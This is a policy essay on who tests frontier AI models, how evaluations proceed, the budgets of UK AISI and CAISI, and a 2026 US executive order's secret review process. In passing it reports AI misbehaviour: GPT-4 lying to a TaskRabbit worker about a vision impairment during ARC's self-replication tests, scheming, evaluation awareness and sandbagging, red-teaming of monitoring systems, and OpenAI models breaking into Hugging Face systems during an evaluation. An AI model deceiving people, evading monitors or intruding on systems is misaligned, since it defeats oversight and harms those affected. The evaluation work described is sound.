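# Who should test frontier AI models: the capacity of government evaluators and access standards for independent ones

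## Who tests frontier AI models, and the steps of a test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is built. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies make them. Before releasing a model, these companies test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying to users. These structured tests are called evaluations, and they can measure what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them.

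Developers test their own models but have a commercial interest in the result, so governments and independent organizations test some models too. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government promised that AI developers would not be "marking their own homework". Nobody has yet settled whether a public body, independent organizations or some combination should judge the models instead, or what a company must give outside testers for their results to be worth much.

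### The testers

Developers test their own models from training onwards. OpenAI tested the capability, behaviour and safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. It assesses capability under its Preparedness Framework, whose top threshold is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. To test behaviour, OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For safeguards, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*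 (2026) describes repeated rounds of jailbreaking, or attempts to talk the model out of its refusals. Anthropic also tests its own models and writes reports on the risk that they will commit sabotage.

Government institutes are public bodies that run tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) started with a brief that ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and focuses on capabilities that matter to national security. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority agreed in 2023 to build evaluation tools with the British institute.

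Third-party evaluators are organizations outside both AI developers and governments. Most of the well-known ones specialize. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how much a model can do on its own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues an aim of its own while appearing to cooperate. SecureBio tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Third-party evaluators can also do work other than testing models. METR has reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has also announced a partnership that will give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access much like an employee's.

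### How outside testing began

In August 2022 OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and more than 50 took part before the model came out in March 2023. Most looked for problems in their own fields, such as chemistry, law or disinformation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown without human help.

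A language model on its own only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this system, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. It broke the question into smaller tasks: carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces and hiring people online for small jobs. In the best-known example, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

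ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it had no access to the final version, which could take in more text at once and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could reach a reliable judgement about the launched model. OpenAI launched the model without that judgement. Barnes, in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* (2023), called ARC a "third-party evaluator" for OpenAI and Anthropic. The team behind the test later became METR.

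Governments became involved in November 2023. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) announced the US institute on 1 November, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tasked with producing guidelines, tools and benchmarks. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would also provide test environments for researchers and work with its British equivalent. The British institute opened the next day, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a government taskforce that had spent four months assembling a team. According to the UK government, states and companies at the summit agreed that both had a part in testing models before and after release.

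The American AI Safety Institute had no formal agreement giving it access to models until 29 August 2024, when it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024) says the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also allow testing in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A spokesperson told Axios that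 the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

### One test from start to finish

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairly typical example of what happens between a developer's invitation and a model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the evaluator's side, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms.

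The two parties first agree on which risks and model versions the test will cover and how many days it will take. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, whatever the result, and some decline. SecureBio thanked OpenAI's Preparedness Team for the "opportunity" to test Sol, which the company could have kept to itself. The company can also decide how much time the evaluator gets. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that, for the later test of GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio reduced its scope and received four of the five agreed business days.

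The developer then gives testers access to the model and decides how deep that access goes. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and SecureBio had several of Sol. It presented its results for one that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate". An outsider cannot easily check such a statement, and if the company releases a different version, the results describe a model that the public never uses. SecureBio also had a "railfree" version of that checkpoint, more often called a helpful-only model, which answers harmful requests too. Without one, a tester may mistake a refusal for ignorance. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers helpful-only versions and let several others read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, where they could look for signs of deliberate underperformance.

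The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator tries to bring out everything the model can do through better prompts, tools, more time to reason or further training. ARC's small program for GPT-4 was one example. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio ran the newer of two checkpoints at a very high reasoning setting. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and some ways to improve it, especially fine-tuning, require the developer's permission while the model is still private.

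Evaluators have the most independence when running the tasks. SecureBio chose three tests to run on Sol: the Virology Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World-Class Bio. Some tests of this kind ask the model to pick every correct option, and others ask for a free answer that graders mark against a rubric. The questions range from general biology to troubleshooting work on biological agents that someone could turn into weapons.

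Evaluators also have to interpret the scores. In that other assessment, SecureBio weighed strong high-level reasoning against blind spots on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, and concluded that help with sophisticated planning by experts remained a critical concern. That conclusion is as much a judgement about people and laboratories as about the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test settings. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently in it, which is known as evaluation awareness. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation in its own alignment results for Astra. The developer can help evaluators interpret results if it chooses to share what it knows about the model's training and earlier results.

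The draft report then goes to the company. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, an unreleased model, its outputs and anything the evaluator discovers with it are OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It has let METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular publish their own reports, but readers can't tell from these how often OpenAI asked for changes or refused permission. If a company shelves a model, the evaluator's findings may go unpublished, at least until the duty of confidentiality ends (after two years in one of the excerpts, later for trade secrets).

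SecureBio published a summary of its Sol results and a full technical report with every benchmark score. The developer usually publishes its own shorter account in the system card, the safety document released with a model, but NPR found that these accounts can give little detail on how testers reached their results. The company has normally decided whether to release the model before outsiders can read either account. Ideally, the findings inform a process that Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR, in which the model is tested, fixed and tested again before the release decision. The developer makes the fixes and the decision, and the evaluator can only advise.

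### What outside tests add

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment. The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests by repeating them, reviewing their design, or examining whether the results support the conclusion that the model is safe. The second is robustness, in which outsiders test the same safety claims with independent methods, as METR and Apollo do, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. The third is supplementation, in which outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

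Each function needs different things and catches different mistakes. To repeat a test, an assessor needs a near-identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. An assessor who reviews methods needs the documents and perhaps no model, but will not notice if someone ran a sound test badly. OpenAI chose a methods review for gpt-oss, its models that anyone can download and retrain. It had fine-tuned harmful versions of these models to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve, and few outside the big laboratories have the equipment to run that experiment. So OpenAI showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks, changed some of its procedure on their advice, and gave reasons where it did not follow that advice.

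Supplementation is the weakest of the three as a check. When OpenAI asked biologists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice, the company learned something its standard tests might have missed, but the biologists were adding to its assessment, not auditing it. The Forum is a body of developers, and its whole scheme starts from the developer's own assessment and lets the developer decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. A government needs something more if it wants assurance about a company that would rather not be tested.

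### Three arrangements

One option is government-only testing, in which a public institute is the sole outside tester. It can draw on classified knowledge and experts from across government, and it depends less on the companies' goodwill than a small nonprofit does. The main doubt is whether it has the budget and staff to keep up. Another option is third-party testing, in which independent organizations do the work and government at most sets the rules. This brings in more methods and specialists, but it also raises the questions of who counts as qualified and who pays. A third option is a mix, in which government could, for example, take the questions that need secret information and third parties could take others. Something like this already exists, since OpenAI works with CAISI, UK AISI and private assessors, but it came about through separate voluntary deals rather than an overall plan.

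The steps above depend less than one might expect on which of these runs the test. CAISI, too, gets unreleased models because companies agree to supply them, and NIST describes the product improvements that follow from its tests as "voluntary". Receiving the wrong checkpoint hampers a public institute as much as it does a nonprofit.

None of the three removes the need for the developer's own testing. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. Its members have an interest in that view, but the facts also support it. The developer has the model months before anyone else. It can test successive checkpoints while there is still time to change the training, it holds records of its staff's daily use, and only it can fix the problems found in testing.

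## Whether government testers can keep up with new models

A government that relies on its own institute has to test each important model before release and be ready for the next one soon afterwards. This is harder for the United States than for Britain, because most frontier developers are in the United States and its institute has much less money.

### Budgets, staff and output

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The sum is formally a ceiling. The statement that accompanied the spending bill, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to $10,000,000" for the center out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization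 Fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, adds half of the loan to the appropriation and puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million.

Britain's AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The computing figure is the value of national computers the institute can use, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of budgets.

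Press reports disagree about the size of the gap. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Both can be right, depending on whether the loan is counted. At exchange rates between $1.25 and $1.35 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is worth between $83 million and $89 million. That is eight to nine times CAISI's $10 million without the loan, and between five and a half and six times the $15 million with it. The loan's two years ended in September 2026, so an eighth better describes the position since then. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives an older ratio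 of one-tenth, but the British figure it lists is the institute's initial funding of £100 million, not a yearly budget.

CAISI's staff numbers are harder to establish. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions under artificial intelligence for 2026, but these cover all of NIST's AI work. CAISI also gets help from experts at other agencies, who join some of its evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group it convenes. However, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials, which would be a real loss for such a small office.

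NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if CAISI did all of them after its first access agreements in August 2024. That is a good pace for an office of this size, but it is unclear how much work the count represents, because NIST did not say how long an evaluation lasts or whether a model tested in three fields counts once or three times. If each evaluation took one team 20 working days, about two full-time teams could have done them all.

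Published reports are much rarer than evaluations. NIST planned to publish four reports on frontier models in 2027 on its present budget. It made that plan before June 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

### How much testing new models need

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, lists nine launches of record-setting models from August 2025 to June 2026. Suppose that an institute tests each of them in four risk areas, for example cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Suppose also that each test takes one team 20 business days. The number of teams needed is then

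models × risk areas × days per test ÷ working days available

which comes to 9 × 4 × 20 = 720 team-days, or 3.4 teams over about 210 working days. None of these inputs is certain, and the answer changes a good deal with them.

| Case | Team-days | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case: nine models, four risk areas, 20 days each | 720 | 3.4 |
| Five days for each test instead of 20 | 180 | 0.9 |
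| Basic case plus three models that never reach the public | 960 | 4.6 |
| Basic case plus a ten-day test of an earlier checkpoint of each model | 1,080 | 5.1 |
| Basic case plus nine other models | 1,440 | 6.9 |
| Eighteen models, each with an earlier checkpoint | 2,160 | 10.3 |

The five-day case is close to real practice, since SecureBio had agreed on five business days for its test of GPT-6 Astra. At that speed, one team could test every record-setting model in all four areas. An institute can therefore seem to keep up just because its tests are short.

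The larger cases are realistic too. CAISI's job goes beyond record-setting models and includes testing Chinese models that may trail the American leaders. It has also tested models that remain unreleased, which a count of public launches leaves out. Companies also use new models internally before release. If the concern is that a model could do damage inside the company, a test just before launch comes too late, and CAISI needs to test an earlier checkpoint.

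Averages also don't show when models arrive. Four teams, one for each risk area, would cover the basic case, with each team busy for 180 of the 210 days. This works well if a model arrives every 23 working days. But if two companies launch in the same week, the institute needs eight teams for the next month. With only four, it must test one model late or test both badly.

Queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the wait. When jobs arrive at random and each takes the same time, the long-run average wait, measured in job lengths, is ρ / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of time that the team is busy. Here ρ is 180/210, or 6/7, so the average wait is three job lengths, or 60 working days before a 20-day test can start. Real launches are not completely random, and developers usually give some notice, so 60 days is probably too high. Still, having two teams in each area would cut the wait to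 two or three days. But more than half of the time, each of those eight teams would have no model to test. They could use that time to build new tests, but an agency that answers to Congress for the number of reports it publishes may find the spare capacity hard to defend.

None of this is very expensive by government standards. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. With teams of five, annual staff costs would be about $6 million in the basic case and about $18 million in the heaviest case in the table. Teams of ten would cost twice as much. CAISI could pay for the basic case out of its appropriation if it did little else, but it could not pay for the heavier cases.

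CAISI has a lot to do besides running tests, and developing tests and standards is a bigger job. IFP priced everything that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI. It estimated $13.7 million a year for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, and $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. IFP assumes that an institute can build most of its tests early and use them for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work later.

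That assumption looks optimistic. The phishing task that ARC gave GPT-4 is no use for deciding whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, though the two are less than four years apart. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer show which of two new models is more dangerous, and someone has to write a harder one. If tests need replacing every year or two, the engineers will never be free for other work.

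Each test also takes more work as models improve. According to IFP, evaluators must do elicitation and also read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it found an answer by brute force or failed only because the question was flawed. A model that can work on one task for many hours produces more reasoning to read, so the estimated 20 days may be too few for the next generation of models.

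### What the better-funded institute achieves

With about eight times CAISI's appropriation, UK AISI can research seven areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control, autonomy, influence on people, and society's resilience to AI. It tests leading models before and after release. It also has more than £15 million for research grants and gives away evaluation tools such as Inspect, so other testers don't have to write their own.

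Some evidence suggests that this work finds real problems. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Developers have no obvious reason to credit the institute falsely, so these listings are good evidence that it finds weaknesses the companies had missed and thought worth reporting.

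The same two cards credit no vulnerabilities to CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute has been more adept, and it may be right, but a missing credit is much weaker evidence than a credit, because the developer decides what goes into the card. CAISI's agreements also allow classified testing, and a company could not publish a classified finding. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, possibly after the company had finished the card. The two institutes have also agreed to share research and testing, so a card could credit one of them for something both had worked on.

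Readers could normally judge CAISI's testers from its own reports, but the halt in publication has made that impossible for recent models. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found nothing or found a great deal and told only the company and the White House. The missing credits do show that CAISI gives the public less reason to trust these models than UK AISI does, but they are weak evidence of how good its testers are.

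UK AISI and CAISI differ in their connections as well as their funding. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and several of its research leaders had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. CAISI would not get the same connections by spending the same amount.

### Proposals for a larger American institute

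The most modest proposals would roughly double or triple CAISI's budget. The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would add $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million for all of NIST's AI work. About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million to research and published evaluations. NIST would create 34 positions, including five AI evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking, but it counts only 25 full-time equivalents for the first year because the positions would take time to fill.

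With the increase, NIST plans to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. If record-setting models keep coming out at the recent pace, eight reports would not quite be enough to cover each one, and some of the eight would have to cover Chinese models. IFP also points out that the administration drew up the request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

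In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it, less than the administration wanted. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the center will eventually need close to $100 million a year. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the exact need. Transformer attributes the low figure to a procedural rule that prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million a year would let CAISI do its present work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

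A separate draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorize the full $100 million. As of July 2026, they had not introduced it, and a dispute over how far it should override state laws made it unlikely to pass in that Congress.

Think tanks have estimated what CAISI needs from the work it would do. IFP's "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year, almost exactly the administration's request, and could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84 million. It could test more widely and more often, work closely with intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects, and help lead work on international standards. The FAS memo proposes a larger center, CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff, an annual budget of $67–155 million and another $155–275 million to set it up. Much of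 what CAISI+ would add is secure computing. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds a copy has to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing it. The memo therefore proposes a facility cut off from outside networks, perhaps with only 128 to 512 advanced chips but protected against the most capable attackers.

The annual figures are close to one another and to the British budget, but this is weaker support than it seems, because neither IFP nor the FAS memo starts from the number of models that need testing. IFP compared its staffing estimates with UK AISI's, and the FAS memo also uses the British institute as a reference point. The workload estimate suggests that $27 million would pay for prompt tests of the record-setting models if CAISI spent most of it on testing. The larger sums make sense if the government also wants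 to invent new tests, host model weights and study AI progress abroad. These are reasonable goals, but most of an $84 million or $100 million budget would go to work other than testing the next model.

Besides Congress, NIST itself could provide money for CAISI. IFP notes that NIST's leaders have wide discretion over the account that funds its laboratories and could shift some of it to CAISI. The same budget request, however, cuts many of those laboratories' programs, so the money would come from laboratories that already face cuts.

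Turning money into testing capacity also takes time. According to the FAS memo, CAISI+ would reach full strength only after 18 months, with construction of the secure facility starting in the second year. At the recent rate, companies would launch about 16 more record-setting models in that time.

Hiring may take longest. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. In its request, NIST budgets about $144,000 or $169,000 for each new scientist. IFP assumes an average of $195,200 and says senior people would need more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which implies that most will go back to industry.

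The second FAS proposal would avoid the civil service. The Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that a private organization runs for the government and that can set its own pay. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is the best-known example. A small center would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, but recent ones have taken about 18 months to set up. FAS expects the center to attract researchers partly because they could choose important problems and publish their findings. If so, the halt in publication has removed one of CAISI's few advantages over companies in hiring. Some people still join despite the lower pay. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on alignment at OpenAI. But hiring a hundred such people at lower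 pay would be harder than hiring a few.

Automation could reduce the number of people needed, because software can put the same questions to every new model and mark many of the answers. If it halved the time for each test, the basic case would need 1.7 teams instead of 3.4. The saving is largest for tests with fixed questions and a clear marking scheme, like the ones SecureBio used, and smallest where an expert has to think of an attack that nobody has tried. An institute could also use another AI model to read the long transcripts, but staff would then have to check for anything that model missed. The second model might well have the same weaknesses as the one being tested, particularly if the same company made both.

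### Limits that a larger budget leaves in place

Government testers cannot start until the developer hands over the model, however many teams they have. If a company allows five days, a well-funded institute can put a separate team on every risk area at once, but it cannot fit a month of trial and error into that time. Eliciting a model's capabilities depends on trying something, reading the result and trying something else, so doubling the staff does not halve the time it takes.

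Access has the same problem. A secure facility would let CAISI hold model weights safely, and FAS is right that CAISI will be unable to run some tests without one. But CAISI would have no weights to hold there unless companies agreed to supply them or the law required it. The CAISI+ memo therefore treats legal powers separately from funding. It asks the White House to study whether existing laws could support access to models for safety tests, or subpoenas after an incident, and to tell Congress where new powers are needed.

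The British institute has a larger budget than CAISI and more influence within its own government, but it lacks direct regulatory powers, and its findings don't bind companies any more than CAISI's do. Transformer complains that nobody in the US federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the testers. A budget of $100 million wouldn't create that duty.

Some questions also have no reliable testing method, whatever the budget. IFP describes detecting backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) and testing how well models resist attack as open research problems. More researchers would probably help, and IFP thinks the field could add many before each new one contributed much less. But nobody can promise to solve these problems in time for a particular launch, and a team with a month and good access can still miss a danger if it has no reliable method.

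## How the US government's own testing process works, and who can check it

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model could find and exploit new software flaws far faster than people can. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a process for the government to examine such models before release. Outside evaluators have no guaranteed part in the process, so it is a good case for judging what happens when a government keeps testing to itself.

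### From secret benchmark to release

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models and puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to develop a classified "benchmarking process" to test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to consult several White House advisers and the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, which is part of NIST. Commerce was a late addition to the list of those consulted, according to *Artificial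 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order gives the NSA director the key decision, but its wording leaves some doubt about which decision that is. The sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follows a clause about determining the threshold. Read literally, the order has the director set the threshold and names nobody to judge whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the sentence to cover both decisions. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote in a letter that his office published with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the agencies set the threshold together and the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Under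 each reading, the director must first consult CISA and two White House advisers but does not have to consult Commerce.

A developer that takes part asks the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The two then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such help.

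In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as the period before public release. The government therefore gets the model first, then the partners, then the public, with no fixed interval between the partners' access and the public launch.

The draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days, and BGR reports that some in the industry wanted 14. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a launch. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes him saying these are calendar days. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, enough for one 20-day test, as assumed in the workload estimate above, but not for a second test after the developer fixes the problems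 found in the first. The period can also be shorter, since 30 days is the maximum.

Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the section to create a licence or permit for new models. It also does not specify what officials should do if the tests go badly.

### The framework that the public cannot read

The order also required a "voluntary framework" setting out the practical rules. The White House announced on 3 August that officials had completed it on time, and presented it to companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported that attendees could not scan or photograph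 the document, so even the companies that apply it are working largely from memory.

The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people who were briefed on it. Several of them told Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does. A month later, one source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean", and sources still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would look at its model.

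Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing this late avoids the problem ARC had with GPT-4, when it never saw the final version. But the government gets no early look at models that companies already use internally.

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported no sign of when the administration might publish it. The White House does not appear to have published it since, and in October the Federation was still asking for public criteria for trusted partners.

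People on both sides of the debate over regulation have objected to this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026): "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears heavy regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor also reported a concern that firms left out of the briefing may not submit their models because they know too little about the terms. It is hard to see how the secrecy improves security, since a rule about who keeps the access logs, for example, would not help an attacker much.

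### The case for testing inside government

The best reason for giving this work to a government is its knowledge of security threats. Testing a model's cyber capabilities requires some knowledge of what attackers can already do and which systems they want to get into. A private evaluator can show that a model writes working exploits for a certain kind of flaw, but the NSA, which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, can judge whether that would give a hostile state anything it lacks. Even Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish again, called the NSA's expertise "world-class" and critical to this work. Microsoft has large testing teams of its own, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise", as Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*.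 Her claim is plausible, though Microsoft had just signed an agreement with CAISI and was unlikely to say otherwise.

Only staff with security clearances can use this knowledge, and the government decides who gets a clearance. Cleared testers can read the intelligence, build it into a test and discuss the results with a developer in a classified setting. There are also good reasons to keep such a test secret. If the questions became public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer be very informative. Criminals could also use a detailed report on what a model can attack to choose which model to steal or jailbreak.

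Government testers sell nothing to the developer and will not lose a contract over an unwelcome finding, but they work for an administration with other interests. The order opens with a promise not to "stifle" American AI companies, and the government is also a customer of such companies. Earlier in 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Government employees who test Anthropic's models may therefore have superiors who are in a dispute with the company.

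Finally, a government can act on what it finds. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and within hours the company had switched both off worldwide. METR or Apollo Research could publish an alarming report but could not order a company to restrict access to a model. A government also answers to voters and legislators for how it uses this power, provided they can find out what it did.

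### Who could catch a mistake

The Federation's main objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the government to catch errors. If the literal reading of the order is right, the director may only set the threshold, but the objection still mostly holds because whoever applies it also works in secret inside the government. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models reach the public without a review, and nobody outside knows they came close to it. If it is too low, companies submit models that pose little risk and use up the testers' time. With a public benchmark, a university researcher could notice either error by running the test on a released model.

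Testing can stay secret while someone other than the NSA checks the NSA's work. The Federation suggests that federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities, could act as outside assessors, while cleared agencies would keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because nobody can now tell whether a given bank or utility should qualify. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to a company, and a hospital without it may have to wait while others fix their systems. Axios noted in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was also unclear in August whether foreign governments could qualify.

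The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under review. Sacks said the process was for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, not for every new version. The review comes just before release, which is too late to prevent incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal evaluation. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, raised this gap in an August letter to the Treasury Secretary (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). The framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

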